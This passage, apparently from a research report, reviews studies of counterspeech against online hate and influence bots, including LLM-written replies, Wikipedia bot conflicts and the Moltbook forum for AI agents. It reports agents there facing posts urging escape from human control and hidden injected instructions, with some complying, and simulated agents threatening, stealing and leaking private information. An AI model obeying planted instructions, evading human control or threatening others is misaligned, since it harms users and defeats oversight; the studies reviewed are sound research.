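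Four weeks later, 5.1 percent of the authors who got no reply had deleted their tweet, compared with 8.7 percent of those who received any of the three appeals to empathy (p = 0.003). That is one extra deletion for every 28 replies. The effect is 0.14 standard deviations, below the 0.2 that researchers conventionally call small. Among authors who received only disapproval, 6.6 percent deleted their tweet, too close to the control group's rate to count as an effect. The three appeals worked about equally well, though asking authors to remember an attack on themselves may have worked slightly better.

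The replies did not clearly change what recipients posted afterwards. Xenophobic tweets made up 0.6 percent of later posts in the control group and 0.3 percent in the group that received an appeal to empathy, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Few authors conceded anything in public. Gennaro and colleagues classified the authors' 418 answers as 13 apologies, 180 attacks or repetitions of the original message, and 225 neutral responses. A counterspeaker who judged the campaign by these answers would have thought it was failing, even though some authors were deleting their tweets. Authors sent fewer than 0.3 answers per counterspeech message, far below the ratio of 1 at which an exchange sustains itself. Most people let the exchange end, whereas a bot with a fixed reply rule would have kept answering.

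Twitter's enforcement had a larger effect than the replies. Appeals to empathy led to about 39 extra deletions among the 1,093 authors who received them. During the same four weeks, Twitter suspended 253 of the 2,441 accounts originally in the trial.

Researchers ran the counterspeakers in this trial as six fake accounts, gave them photographs of distant figures seen from behind, and bought each about 900 followers. The hurt friend or colleague was therefore presumably invented, like the niece of Marta, the influence bot in the vaccination example. An openly automated counterspeaker could not honestly send that message, though it could ask authors to remember being attacked.

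People who have just started posting hate may be easier to discourage. In *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers*, Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2024) studied 104 hate forums on Reddit. They matched newcomers whose first comment contained hate speech into 16,513 sets of three similar people. One newcomer in each set got no reply, one got counterspeech and one got some other reply. Those who got counterspeech were less likely to keep posting in the forum, and those who got hateful replies were more likely to. Matching can account only for differences that researchers can measure, and a newcomer who leaves one forum may post the same things in another. Still, the result is evidence against the fear that opposition generally hardens newcomers.

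Much of the counterspeech on these forums was rude. Software that scores how likely a comment is to drive people out of a discussion rated it 88 percent more toxic than the forums' non-hateful posts. Toxic replies had no visible benefit over civil ones. They deterred no more newcomers, and the people who received them were more likely to stay hostile in the same thread.

### What a reply from a model does to the author

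A language model can tailor its reply to a particular post, which a stock message cannot. Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, tested whether this helps. In June and July 2024 they found 2,664 people who had posted hate on X and randomly assigned each to receive no reply or one of four kinds of reply. Some replies appealed to empathy, and others warned that such posts could damage the author's reputation or career. For each approach, half the replies were stock messages and half were two or three short sentences that Meta's Llama 3 70B wrote about the specific post. The researchers registered their plan in advance and checked every message before sending it.

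| Reply | Authors who deleted the post | Hateful posts in the next two weeks | Change in toxicity of the author's posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 9.07 | +3.4% |
| Stock appeal to empathy | 3.9% | 9.20 | +3.0% |
| Tailored appeal to empathy | 3.7% | 8.18 | +9.7% |
| Stock warning | 7.7% | 8.04 | +1.9% |
| Tailored warning | 5.2% | 9.16 | +4.5% |

These are raw averages. Bär and colleagues then adjusted for differences between the authors, such as how much hate they had posted before. Only the stock warning clearly reduced hateful posting, by 1.03 posts per author (p = 0.022), or about 11 percent. Authors who received a tailored warning wrote 0.84 more hateful posts than those who received a stock one (p = 0.032).

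Users were 2.9 percentage points less likely to delete their post after a tailored appeal to empathy than after no reply (p = 0.035), and 2.6 points less likely after a stock appeal (p = 0.055). None of the four types of reply changed toxicity significantly compared with no reply, but toxicity rose 2.8 points more after tailored appeals than after stock ones (p = 0.048).

"Backfire" therefore covers two different results. Tailored warnings did worse than stock warnings but not measurably worse than saying nothing. Tailored appeals to empathy did worse than saying nothing, though only on deletions.

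The harm from tailoring and the benefit of stock warnings are equally uncertain. The main analysis makes 18 comparisons, of which four were significant at the 0.05 level. Chance alone would produce about one. Even the strongest of the four, the effect of the stock warning, would not remain significant after a standard correction for 18 tests. A cautious reader would treat this trial as evidence that tailoring failed to help, and as a hint that it might hurt.

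Bär and colleagues suggest that people recognised the tailored replies as machine-written and felt deceived, or disliked receiving empathy from a machine, but they did not ask the recipients. This also cannot fully explain the drop in deletions, because the stock appeals, which people had written, lowered deletions almost as much. To explain why their results were worse than those of earlier trials, they point to changes at X, which had reportedly become more hostile and where hateful users may have expected fewer consequences. After receiving a tailored appeal to empathy, paying subscribers, whose posts X promotes, wrote more hateful posts than non-subscribers, which fits the explanation about X but does not establish it.

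Newer research suggests that the kind of tailoring matters. In *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) had a model reply to toxic comments from American political forums on Reddit. Depending on the version, the model could also see earlier messages in the thread and ten of the commenter's previous comments, and some versions had extra training on counterspeech or on Reddit conversations. About 4,800 paid raters compared six tailored versions with a generic one.

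Two of the six versions did as well as the generic one or better. When raters saw only the toxic comment and the reply, they judged the version with both the thread and the comment author's history significantly more likely to persuade that author. The other four did worse on nearly every measure, although raters thought they sounded more human. Sounding human evidently does not make a reply persuasive, which weakens the case that machine-sounding replies explain Bär's results.

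The extra training seems to have made the replies worse. One of the four poor versions was given the same thread and history as the best one and differed only in its training. In 91 percent of its replies, it neither addressed the author nor appealed to any standard of behaviour, and 9 percent of its replies were toxic. Almost a fifth of the Reddit exchanges in its training data had been toxic. This version nevertheless scored among the best on automatic measures of text quality, so a team that chose its counterspeech bot by those scores could easily have deployed one that posted toxic replies.

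Cima and colleagues posted none of these replies. Their raters guessed whether a message would persuade somebody else, and often disagreed with one another. Although the study is recent, it used Llama 2 13B, which is older and much smaller than the model Bär used. None of these trials tested replies from a model newer than Llama 3 on people who had posted hate speech, so the disappointing results may be partly due to weak writing. Better writing would help less if these people object to hearing from a machine at all.

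### What bystanders do

Bystanders' likes are a rough measure of whether a reply discourages support. In the trial by Gennaro and colleagues, tweets that nobody answered received an average of 1.98 likes over four weeks, compared with 0.91 for tweets answered with an appeal to empathy and 1.50 for those answered with disapproval. Only the appeals to empathy had a significant effect (p = 0.04), and that effect was no longer significant at the usual threshold after a correction for testing several outcomes (p = 0.08). Retweets also fell, but not significantly.

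Part of the drop in likes occurred because the researchers counted deleted tweets as having zero likes. But if the deleted tweets were typical, the extra deletions would have lowered the average only from 1.98 to about 1.90. The rest of the drop, if it is real, came from people who saw the tweet and did not click "like".

In *LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech*, Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues (2023) looked for the same effect with machine-written replies. They built a system that searched Polish Twitter four times a day for hate speech against Ukrainian refugees. It matched each hateful tweet with three relevant items from a list of 23 verified articles, and GPT-4 used them to write a reply. Over four weeks in August and September 2023, the team posted 753 replies and left a randomly chosen comparison group of 729 tweets unanswered. They measured engagement as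 new likes divided by new views.

Replies reduced engagement by 23 percent on hateful tweets that had started a thread and gained at least ten views after the bot replied, the only significant result of four. Among thread-starting tweets that gained at least 100 views, the drop was 8 percent and could have been chance. Hateful tweets that were themselves replies showed no reliable change. Podolak and colleagues think that few readers look far enough down a thread to see an answer to a reply. This is plausible, but it does not explain why the effect was weaker on tweets that more people saw. The cut-offs are also a problem because they count views gained after the bot replied, and the reply may have affected which tweets reached them.

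The figures show no sign that answering a post enlarged its audience, which was the danger for the charity's bot in the vaccination example. Among thread-starting tweets that gained at least ten views, the typical answered tweet gained 78 and the typical unanswered one about 88. The top quarter of unanswered tweets each gained more than 1,700 views, while the top quarter of answered tweets each gained more than about 600. A gap that large might mean that the unanswered tweets were already more popular. A bot that answered hundreds of times in the same thread could also affect the ranking quite differently from one that answered once.

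GPT-4's replies cost about five cents each, excluding the cost of human review. Reviewers rejected 406 of 1,282 drafts, including 238, nearly one in five of all drafts, that responded to tweets that were not hate speech. An unsupervised bot would have rebuked those users for hate speech they had not posted. Other rejected drafts were off topic or contained invented facts. The experiment therefore tested a counterspeech bot whose replies were screened by people.

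### An openly labelled bot and its readers

Wang and colleagues directly questioned 52 bystanders aged 18 to 27, recruited through the Chinese messaging service WeChat. All were interested in sensitive topics and opposed to hate speech, but usually stayed silent when they saw it. The researchers' bot, Civilbot, used replies from GPT-5, the newest model in any of these experiments, and was labeled as an official agent of the platform.

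Each participant chose eight questions to read about on a simulated forum modelled on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. Each question had a few neutral answers followed by a real hateful post from Zhihu. Participants answered a short questionnaire, then saw Civilbot's reply. They could like the reply or write their own comment before answering a second questionnaire. Across the eight questions, Civilbot's replies covered every combination of reasoning or emotion, a friendly or sharp tone, and a question or statement. Wang and colleagues interviewed the participants afterwards.

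On a five-point scale, participants gave Civilbot 3.33 for credibility and 3.31 for overall agreement, but only 2.84 for the strength of its reasons. Many found its arguments formulaic or irrelevant. One participant said that refuting people requires finding out why they believe what they do, and that Civilbot just gave a generic reply.

Replies that used facts and reasoning scored clearly better than those that used emotion, especially in a friendly tone. Several participants felt that solidarity with a group was hollow coming from software. "It's just typing words," one said of such a message, adding that the same words from a person would be believable. This may be relevant to Bär's results with empathy, though Civilbot's readers knew they were reading a bot, while Bär's recipients had to guess.

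Tone, reasoning and phrasing each had no significant effect on participants' confidence in opposing hate or their willingness to do so. Both rose only slightly overall. Good and bad replies each encouraged some people to join in and discouraged others, so these reactions may have partly cancelled out. Some who left the arguing to Civilbot still liked its replies, which let them object without starting a fight. One participant who was discouraged by a poor reply explained that "AI knows this topic better than me".

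Some participants said they valued Civilbot's presence because, in a thread full of abuse, it reassured them that most people did not share the abuser's views. One expected it to end arguments because "people usually won't argue with a robot", but an influence bot would. Others thought that Civilbot sometimes created tension by attacking posts that only expressed opinions, so false alarms like those in the Polish experiment could reduce the audience's goodwill toward a bot as well as wrong the person who wrote the post.

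The experiment had no group that read the hateful posts without a reply, and participants rated each exchange within minutes. It also excluded anyone who agreed with the hateful posts. The results therefore describe how a labelled bot affects people who already agree with it, not whether it can persuade anyone else.

### Two organised sides on German Twitter

Two organised groups in Germany fought over the same audience for several months. Reconquista Germanica was a far-right troll army that aimed to help the party Alternative für Deutschland in the 2017 federal election. Recruits had to prove their politics in interviews, then received daily orders on whom to attack and how. At its peak it may have had about 5,000 active members, each usually running several accounts. A television satirist started Reconquista Internet in response in late April 2018. Within about two weeks 62,000 people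 had joined its chat server, though active membership soon fell to 4,000 or 5,000 and the group had splintered by the end of July. Its members acted without orders. They posted links to threads where someone needed support, and others joined in under a code that called for respect and reason.

Among the human cases that include an open counterspeaker, this is the closest to the full contest. No state took part, however, and nobody has established how much automation either side used.

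Garland, Young and colleagues (2020), in *Impact and dynamics of hate and counter speech online*, collected 181,370 Twitter conversations from 2015 to 2018. Each began with a tweet from one of 23 prominent news organisations, journalists and politicians whose threads the two groups were known to visit. The researchers trained software on about nine million tweets by members of the groups, then used it to label every tweet in the conversations as hate, counterspeech or neutral. The labels therefore show which group a tweet resembles, and a tweet labelled counterspeech may still be hostile. One typical example says that anyone who votes for Alternative für Deutschland votes for Nazis, and few people would consider that a civil rebuttal. Still, human raters' judgements closely matched the software's scores.

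Before May 2018, about 30 percent of the tweets were hate speech and 13 percent were counterspeech. By September, hate speech had fallen to around 25 percent and counterspeech had risen to 21 or 22 percent. Counterspeech also began to attract more likes and longer discussions.

The relationship between hate and counterspeech changed as each side organised. Garland and colleagues used a statistical model that predicts each day's shares of hate and counterspeech from those of earlier days. Before either group existed, more counterspeech tended to be followed by less hate. Once only the far-right side had organised, more counterspeech tended to be followed by more hate and less counterspeech, perhaps because trolls were targeting isolated opponents. After Reconquista Internet formed, more counterspeech tended to be followed by less hate again, and also by further counterspeech. Garland and colleagues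 think people are more willing to speak up when they see that others will support them.

For several months after the counterspeakers' early success, almost any kind of tweet tended to be followed by a more hateful conversation. Large far-right rallies took place in Chemnitz and elsewhere that summer, so the hostility may have been a reaction to those events rather than to counterspeech. By autumn, when a large counter-demonstration took place in Berlin, counterspeech was again steering conversations away from hate.

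The published figures are shares of the conversation, not totals, so it is unclear whether the contest escalated in volume. The two sides' combined share rose from about 43 percent to 46 or 47 percent. The contest model, which assumes that posting takes almost no resources, predicts a far larger rise when a counterspeaker joins.

Observational data like these can show what changed and when, but not what would have happened without Reconquista Internet. Garland and colleagues looked for a suitable comparison group, found none, and make no causal claim. The timing is also open to dispute. In *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions*, Lasser, Herderich and colleagues (2025) reanalysed largely the same conversations, measuring hate and toxicity separately. They found a brief dip after Reconquista Internet appeared, then a new rise that had not reached the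 old level when the data ended.

The large number of conversations also let Lasser and colleagues compare styles of reply. They matched replies to similar tweets from similar users and looked at what the recipient wrote next. They also tracked the same styles across whole threads and from day to day. Plain opinions without insults were followed by the least hate, toxicity and extreme speech, even when they offered no facts. Sarcasm could also help, particularly when organised groups were present. Matching makes these comparisons fairer, but people who reply calmly may also choose calmer opponents, in ways the data do not record.

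The finding about plain opinions seems to conflict with the preference of Civilbot's readers for facts and reasoning. The replies that impress onlookers may differ from those that calm the person being answered. If so, the designers of a counterspeech bot would have to choose which audience to write for.

### What is established for each audience

People who post hate speech sometimes respond to a single reply, but the effect is small and its direction is uncertain. Appeals to empathy increased deletions in 2021 and 2022 but appear to have reduced them in 2024, after the platform changed owners. Nobody has shown that a model's tailored reply changes behaviour more than a stock message does. Both trials also tried to exclude bots, so they cannot show how an influence operation would respond. Deletions would mean little in that case, because an operator can delete an answered post and publish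 the same claim from another account a minute later.

The American and Polish experiments both point to fewer likes from bystanders who might otherwise endorse a hateful post, but both results are borderline. Bystanders who already oppose hate tend to find a labelled bot credible and reassuring, but there is little sign so far that it gets them to speak up. Organised volunteers may get them to speak up, if Garland and colleagues have interpreted the German data correctly, but a crowd of bots could reproduce that effect only by passing for people.

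State propaganda often targets undecided readers, and none of these experiments measured what such readers came to believe. Counterspeakers can usually point to a rule of decency that a hateful post breaks. They can't do this with a claim that a vaccination van made children ill, and a parent who reads it wants to know whether it is true.

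## Bots that answer bots, on Wikipedia and in forums for AI agents

In the trials of counterspeech, at least one side of each exchange was a person, who could lose interest or feel embarrassed. Two programs can keep answering each other indefinitely. Bots on Wikipedia have undone one another's edits since its early years, and a public forum for AI agents, Moltbook, opened in January 2026. Both sites have long records of real software responding to other software. Neither record includes a counterspeaker opposing an influence operation, and few of the exchanges were attempts to persuade the public.

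### Did Wikipedia's bots fight?

Wikipedia's editing bots repair links, remove vandalism and do other repetitive work. A revert undoes another editor's change by restoring an earlier version of the page. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016) counted reverts in 13 language editions over roughly Wikipedia's first ten years and identified 1,549 bots. On the English edition, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times, while the average human editor reverted other people three times.

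Reverts between bots were also more often mutual. In 46 percent of bot pairs on English Wikipedia, each bot had reverted the other at least once, compared with 9 percent of human pairs. The typical gap between reverts was a month, and some exchanges lasted for years. Tsvetkova and colleagues concluded that bots built to cooperate could end up in "continuous disagreement". They also noted that bots edit far more than people do, and that a smaller share of their edits are reverts.

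Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, collected 924,945 reverts between bots in seven languages up to the end of 2016, about 562,000 of them on encyclopedia articles. To see what the bots were doing, they then read the edit histories and the operators' discussions, and sorted the reverts by the summaries that bots attach to their edits.

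Most of the reverts were routine maintenance. In February 2009, for example, an editor changed the dash in the title of the English article on relations between Japan and the United States. A bot called Xqbot then updated an old page that redirected readers to the article. Seven months later another editor changed the dash back, and DarknessBot updated the redirect page again. This restored the page's earlier text, so it counts as one bot reverting another, although both bots ran the same code to do the same job.

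Repairs to forwarding pages and to links between language editions made up 95.8 percent of the reverts on articles. Half of all reverts on articles came at least 62 days after the original edit, and in 93.9 percent of cases the other bot never reverted back on that page. Tsvetkova and colleagues found more mutual reverts because they counted a pair as mutual if the two bots had reverted each other anywhere on Wikipedia. Two link-repairing bots that each edit thousands of articles are likely to revert each other eventually.

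Geiger and Halfaker estimate that about 0.5 percent of the reverts, and at most 4 percent, were real conflict. Both had worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and this may have biased them, but they published their data and code so others can check the result. A greater weakness is that operators write the edit summaries in advance, so a summary may not match the edit. One malfunctioning bot deleted references under summaries that described the edits as rescuing them.

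The number of exchanges between two bots is a poor measure of escalation. An influence bot and a counterspeech bot may post in the same threads thousands of times because both are reacting to the same news stories, without provoking each other. The delay before each reply and the number of times the same pair returns to a thread are better evidence. These measures can also mislead, since some Wikipedia bots repeatedly add and remove the same notice as a page's status changes.

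### Real fights and how they ended

The genuine conflicts between bots came from incompatible instructions or faulty code. Mathbot, for example, maintained lists of mathematical topics and wrote its links in a long form. FrescoBot shortened such links, and Mathbot's next daily update restored the long form. The two bots reverted each other 41 times between April 2010 and October 2012 before anyone noticed. Mathbot's developer fixed the problem once someone reported it.

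A faster fight began in July 2016, when a bug made Cyberbot II remove parts of references that AnomieBOT then repaired. The bots reverted each other 396 times across 15 pages, including 41 times in four days on an article about the foreign relations of the Central African Republic. Their developers agreed on what both bots should do, and Cyberbot II's developer switched it off, fixed the bug and restarted it.

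These fights went on without growing each round, because a Wikipedia page has only one current version and a revert can draw at most one revert in answer. A forum comment can draw a hundred replies, so the reply ratio between two sets of bots could rise above 1 there.

Wikipedia also has rules for stopping its bots. On the English edition, an operator needs approval for each task from the Bot Approvals Group, a committee of volunteers. The operator has to answer complaints, and any administrator can block a bot that malfunctions. The rules limit how often a bot may edit, usually to once every ten seconds. Wikipedians had already noticed and resolved every conflict that Geiger and Halfaker found, though one dispute about Mathbot took two months and 17,500 words of discussion.

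This system depends on operators who identify themselves and want the encyclopedia to work. Tsvetkova and colleagues warn that Wikipedia's monitored bots differ from those that pose as people to spread political propaganda. A charity could register its counterspeech bot and promise to switch it off if it caused trouble, but an influence operation would have little reason to do the same.

### Moltbook, a forum for AI agents

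Moltbook resembles Reddit, except that people are supposed to post only through an AI agent. Meta bought it on 10 March 2026, according to *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026). Its agents typically use OpenClaw, free software that keeps an agent running in the background on its owner's computer. Every few hours at first, and later every 30 minutes, the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook and follows it, reading the feed and sometimes writing a post or comment.

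Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the first 40 days. When a post drew comments, the first usually arrived within a minute. But in 85.6 percent of threads with comments, no comment got a reply, and 91.4 percent of post authors never commented in their own threads.

*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) found that the average comment in Moltbook's first three and a half days drew only 0.07 replies. *Fast Response or Silence* (Eziz, 2026) applied the same measures to Moltbook and Reddit and found much deeper threads on Reddit. On Moltbook, a reply usually came within seconds or not at all.

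The threads may be short more because of the checklist than because of how language models behave. Until about 1 March, the checklist had no step for checking replies to an agent's own posts. Moltbook then made those replies the first priority, but authors had not become more active in their threads when the data ended days later. An operator who wanted arguments could write a stricter instruction and run the agent more often.

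Zerhoudi and colleagues found that as a thread got deeper, more comments either rephrased earlier ones or were unrelated to them. In Holtz's sample, 34.1 percent of all messages were exact copies of others, and seven messages, several of them cryptocurrency advertisements, accounted for 16.1 percent. Some text repeated one phrase over and over, which may have been spam or the output of a malfunctioning model.

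### Hostility and manipulation

Agents rarely disagreed with one another. Zerhoudi and colleagues used software trained on human arguments to classify how comments related to what they answered. It labelled 0.01 percent of these relations as conflict and found no argumentative connection in 64.6 percent. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) classified 318 of 5,839 comments, about 5 percent, as negative in tone.

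Zerhoudi and colleagues labelled 35.6 percent of political posts and comments as toxic, meaning that they contained insults, harassment or hate speech, compared with 3.1 percent of all posts and comments. Politics accounted for only 0.3 percent of the material, so it barely affected the overall rate. The classifier rated almost no political posts and comments as entirely safe, which suggests that it may have been reacting partly to the subject.

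It is unclear whether hostility spread from posts to replies. About 30 percent of toxic comments were under toxic posts, which Zerhoudi and colleagues take as a sign that commenters often brought hostility into harmless threads. But if only about 3 percent of material was toxic, chance would put far fewer than 30 percent of toxic comments under toxic posts, unless those posts attracted many more comments than others. Imitation or provocation could therefore explain some of the toxic replies.

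Manipulation was more common than insult. The same classification labelled 17.3 percent of items manipulative, for example because they used fear or flattery, and another 7.2 percent malicious, a category that includes scams. The ten authors with the most harmful material received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes.

The nearest thing to counterspeech on Moltbook was agents' response to posts that tried to manipulate them. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) covers the site's first nine days, when some posts urged agents to break free of human control and others contained hidden instructions. Only 7.5 percent of responses warned about or reported the attack, while 4.9 percent complied with it and 17 percent discussed it as philosophy. Nobody had assigned these agents to oppose manipulation, so a dedicated counterspeech bot would presumably object more often.

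Zhang and colleagues also report that attack posts scored six times as high as other posts on average, but that average is unreliable. The four highest-scoring posts, which they classify as attacks, received about 2.8 million points in total. Even if all 15,915 attacks they detected had been posts, those four would account for more than half of the attack posts' total score. One agent had also published working code for exploiting a flaw in the voting system. Comment counts are a safer measure, and attack posts drew about twice as many comments as other posts.

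Strict limits changed the agents' behaviour more than advice did. After Moltbook capped what a new agent could do in its first 24 hours, the average number of first-day actions fell by 88 percent. Advice to upvote good posts had little visible effect until it became a step in the checklist. After a ban on cryptocurrency promotion in the main section, such posts fell by 83 percent, but they later surged again. Moltbook was growing and changing throughout, so these before-and-after comparisons cannot isolate each rule's effect.

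### How much of it was people?

A person can tell an agent what to post, and early security flaws also let people post directly as any agent. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used the timing of posts to estimate how often people intervened. An agent following its schedule should post at fairly regular intervals, and prompts from its owner break the pattern. Among 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classified 15.3 percent as autonomous and 54.8 percent as human-influenced, with the rest unclear.

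A security breach made it possible to check this method. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours, and owners then had to reconnect their agents by hand. Agents with irregular timing made up 87.7 percent of those posting in the first six hours after it reopened, compared with 36.9 percent overall, as one would expect if their owners were paying attention. Li also traced six widely noticed phenomena, including an invented religion, and found that none had clearly started with an autonomous agent.

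But irregular timing does not always mean that a person was involved. Zerhoudi and colleagues found it in 99 of the 100 most active agents they checked, and many of those agents acted in bursts less than a second apart, faster than a person could type. Li's human-influenced group may therefore include some agents run by scripts.

The studies also disagree about how many agents shared an operator. Li found four accounts that wrote 32 percent of all comments, and Zhang and colleagues found signs of coordination, such as numbered names or duplicate posts, in 13.7 percent of agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues concluded that there were no bot farms, because nearly every agent they could check was linked to its own X account. But 71 percent of those accounts had no biography and only the default picture, so one person could have opened many of them.

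Moltbook mixes scheduled software with occasional human direction, so it is not evidence of what AI agents do when people leave them alone. It is closer to a real influence operation, which probably also combines the two.

### Simulated arguments

Researchers can give agents opposing views in simulations. *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (Composta, Fontana and colleagues, 2026) based the party loyalties and activity of 100 agents on Italian Twitter users during the 2022 election. The agents posted, replied and updated their opinions over 21 simulated days, and the researchers ran each version ten times. The agents varied less in tone and toxicity than the real users did. Changing the model, the starting network or the way posts were recommended made no significant difference.

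Composta and colleagues also summarise earlier experiments in which agents discussed a question together. When pairs debated whether a ship remains the same ship after its parts have been replaced, agents often adopted their partner's view. In another experiment, agents moved towards accurate information unless researchers instructed them to favour what they already believed. In a third, agents converged on factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat, but polarised over politics.

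Those results apply to agents that are free to change their positions, which neither an influence bot nor a counterspeech bot that relies on verified facts would be. An exchange between two such bots might become repetitive, as Moltbook's deeper threads did, although Moltbook's agents had no instructions to win an argument.

The choice of model can make a simulated argument too polite. In *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025) used a model without the usual safety training because ordinary models tend towards courtesy and agreement. They simulated a technology forum on the defunct site Voat 30 times and compared the results with 30 real months. The simulated threads were longer and more toxic on average, but only the opening posts were more toxic than real ones, while the comments were less toxic. A simulation like this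 could therefore underestimate how unpleasant the replies would become.

Huang (2026), in *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents*, found the same politeness when simulating how hateful posts spread on the social network Bluesky. Agents told to play a user almost never shared the hateful posts, but shared a harmless one 92 percent of the time. The results were more realistic when Huang then asked the model to predict whether a user would share the post.

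In the real Bluesky data, three posts that expressed hate in coded or respectable language drew almost no counterspeech, and at least 97 percent of the people who reposted them shared the hostile view. Three other posts that were more openly aggressive drew substantial counterspeech. If this pattern holds generally, human volunteers may miss the respectable-looking material that an influence operation would prefer. In Huang's simulation, attaching warning labels to hateful posts made them spread further, but the simulation covered only sharing, so it did not test whether replies would have the same effect.

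Agents can also keep up a feud. In *Emergence World* (2026), which simulated towns, agents running on the Grok model began punching, threatening and stealing from one another within hours, and the retaliation lasted for the whole run. A Claude agent broke no rules when it lived among other Claude agents, but in a mixed town it made a threat after another agent burned down its home twice. Agents in these towns could do one another lasting damage, so they had more to retaliate for than they would in a comment-section argument.

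### Which effects of counterspeech survive automation?

Counterspeech can shame the author of a post or change the author's mind. It can also show bystanders that the post breaks a shared norm, support the people under attack, or affect how prominently the platform displays the thread. The table shows whether each effect is likely to persist when software replaces the author, the replier or both. "Measured" means a study observed something close to that combination, and "inferred" means the answer is deduced from other evidence.

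| Effect | Influence bot, human replier | Human author, counterspeech bot | Bots on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaming the author | No (inferred) | Uncertain (measured, with mixed results) | No (inferred) |
| Changing the author's mind | No (inferred) | Unknown | No (inferred) |
| Showing bystanders the norm | Probably (inferred) | Weakly (measured) | Only if readers trust the replier (inferred) |
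| Supporting those under attack | Yes (inferred) | Probably less (measured on onlookers only) | Probably less (inferred) |
| Changing the thread's prominence | Yes (inferred) | No sign of harm from a single reply (measured) | Yes, with a greater risk of harm (inferred) |

An influence bot has no reputation among friends to protect, and its operator may never read the replies it gets. *When Agents Talk* (2026) reports that the beliefs and posting habits of Moltbook's agents come from files written by their owners. According to *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), an agent's behaviour depends mainly on its file and much less on other agents' responses. Disapproval would therefore have little effect unless the operator noticed it and edited the file. Publicly identifying the operator might work better, but would require an investigation.

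A bot might still embarrass a human author somewhat. It could send the stock warning that appeared to reduce hateful posts in the 2024 trial on X. But the recipients in that trial may have believed a person was watching them, and an openly labelled bot would not give that impression.

An influence bot might concede a point, as agents in the simulated discussions often did, but its operator could restart it with the same instructions. The trials of machine-written replies did not measure authors' beliefs, so it is still unknown whether a bot can change a human author's mind.

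The effect on bystanders doesn't depend on the author being human. A reader who takes Marta for a neighbour can still learn from a reply that other neighbours disagree with her. If the reader realises that Marta is a bot, her comment is no longer evidence of local opinion, so exposing her might do as much good as rebutting her.

A labelled bot's objection is weaker evidence of a social norm than a person's, because it shows only what the bot's owner thinks. Still, engagement with some hateful tweets fell after GPT-4 replied in the Polish trial, and some of Civilbot's readers found its presence reassuring even though they knew it was software. When both sides use bots, a reader who recognises them can't tell from their replies how many people hold each view. A counterspeech reply can then help only if the reader trusts the organisation behind it or can check its evidence.

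In a forum like Moltbook, many of the bystanders are bots too, and they also respond to apparent norms. *Got a Secret?* (2026) describes a simulation in which agents became more willing to reveal private information after reading posts that treated this as normal. In an extreme case, one agent did so in 27 of its 29 posts. This suggests that an agent's file does not fully determine its behaviour. A counterspeech bot might therefore change the behaviour of many accounts without reaching any member of the public.

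It may not matter to people under attack whether software wrote the abuse, particularly if they believe a person did. Support from another person could still help them. Some of Civilbot's readers said that solidarity from a bot felt hollow, but they were onlookers, so their reaction is only indirect evidence of how a target would feel. Practical help, such as showing the target that the abuse came from an automated account, may lose less when a bot provides it.

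In the Polish trial, a single automated reply showed no sign of making a hateful tweet more prominent, but Moltbook gives more reason for concern. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that a post's upvotes were almost unrelated to its length but moderately correlated with its number of comments (0.32), probably because upvotes and comments each made the post more visible and so attracted more of the other. Agents with negative ratings often wrote provocative posts, and their posts averaged 63 comments. Two bots that always answered each other could push a false claim up the page in the same way. A counterspeech bot that replied once and then left the thread would reduce that risk, but it would let the influence bot have the last word.

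## What automated argument does to readers' trust and participation

Suppose the charity's bot stays in the thread and exchanges two hundred comments with Marta about the vaccination van, while a few neighbours post in between. Readers can react in three ways. Fatigue means paying less attention to each post, for example by scrolling past most of them. Discounting means believing each post less because a bot may have written it. Withdrawal means posting less or leaving the forum.

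Discounting, fatigue and withdrawal can each occur without the others. Someone can read every comment and believe none, while someone who completely trusts their neighbours' comments can still leave because those comments take too long to find. Fatigue and withdrawal shrink the audience that both sides are competing for. Discounting doesn't shrink the audience, but it makes honest human posts less persuasive along with the bots' posts.

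### How bots dilute the evidence in a thread

Suppose readers want to know which of two claims is true, and a human post backs the true one 60 percent of the time. Each human post then favours the claim it supports by 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5 to 1. An undecided reader who sees six human posts on one side and four on the other has a lead of two posts to go on, and should put the odds at 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 to 1. (This assumes that people make up their own minds instead of copying one another.)

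Now suppose that bots write 90 percent of the posts, split evenly between the sides, and readers can't tell them from people. If 0.6 is the chance that a human post backs the true claim, the chance that any given post does is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.51. A post now favours the claim it backs by only 0.51 to 0.49, so a lead of ten posts is about as strong as the evidence from one human post was before.

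Leads also become smaller. A hundred posts typically split 51 to 49 in favour of the true claim, which gives it odds of about 1.08 to 1. On average, a single post known to be human moves a reader as far towards the truth as all hundred together. Because the reader can't tell which ten posts in the thread are human, about nine tenths of their evidence is lost. A reader who knew, for instance because the platform had checked identities, could recover all of it.

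When the human share of posts falls by a factor of 10, the evidence each post provides falls by a factor of 100. In the contest model, people wrote 2 percent of the feed when both sides could post for a cent. At that share, it takes about 2,500 posts to provide as much evidence as one human post.

When bots argue equally on both sides, they drown out the people in a thread but don't bias a reader who correctly discounts posts that might come from bots. That reader stays undecided, which is all some attackers want. Counterspeech bots that pass for people also dilute the human posts. This applies only to posts that readers treat as testimony. A link to a hospital's statement, for example, keeps its value however many bots are in the thread, provided readers find and open it.

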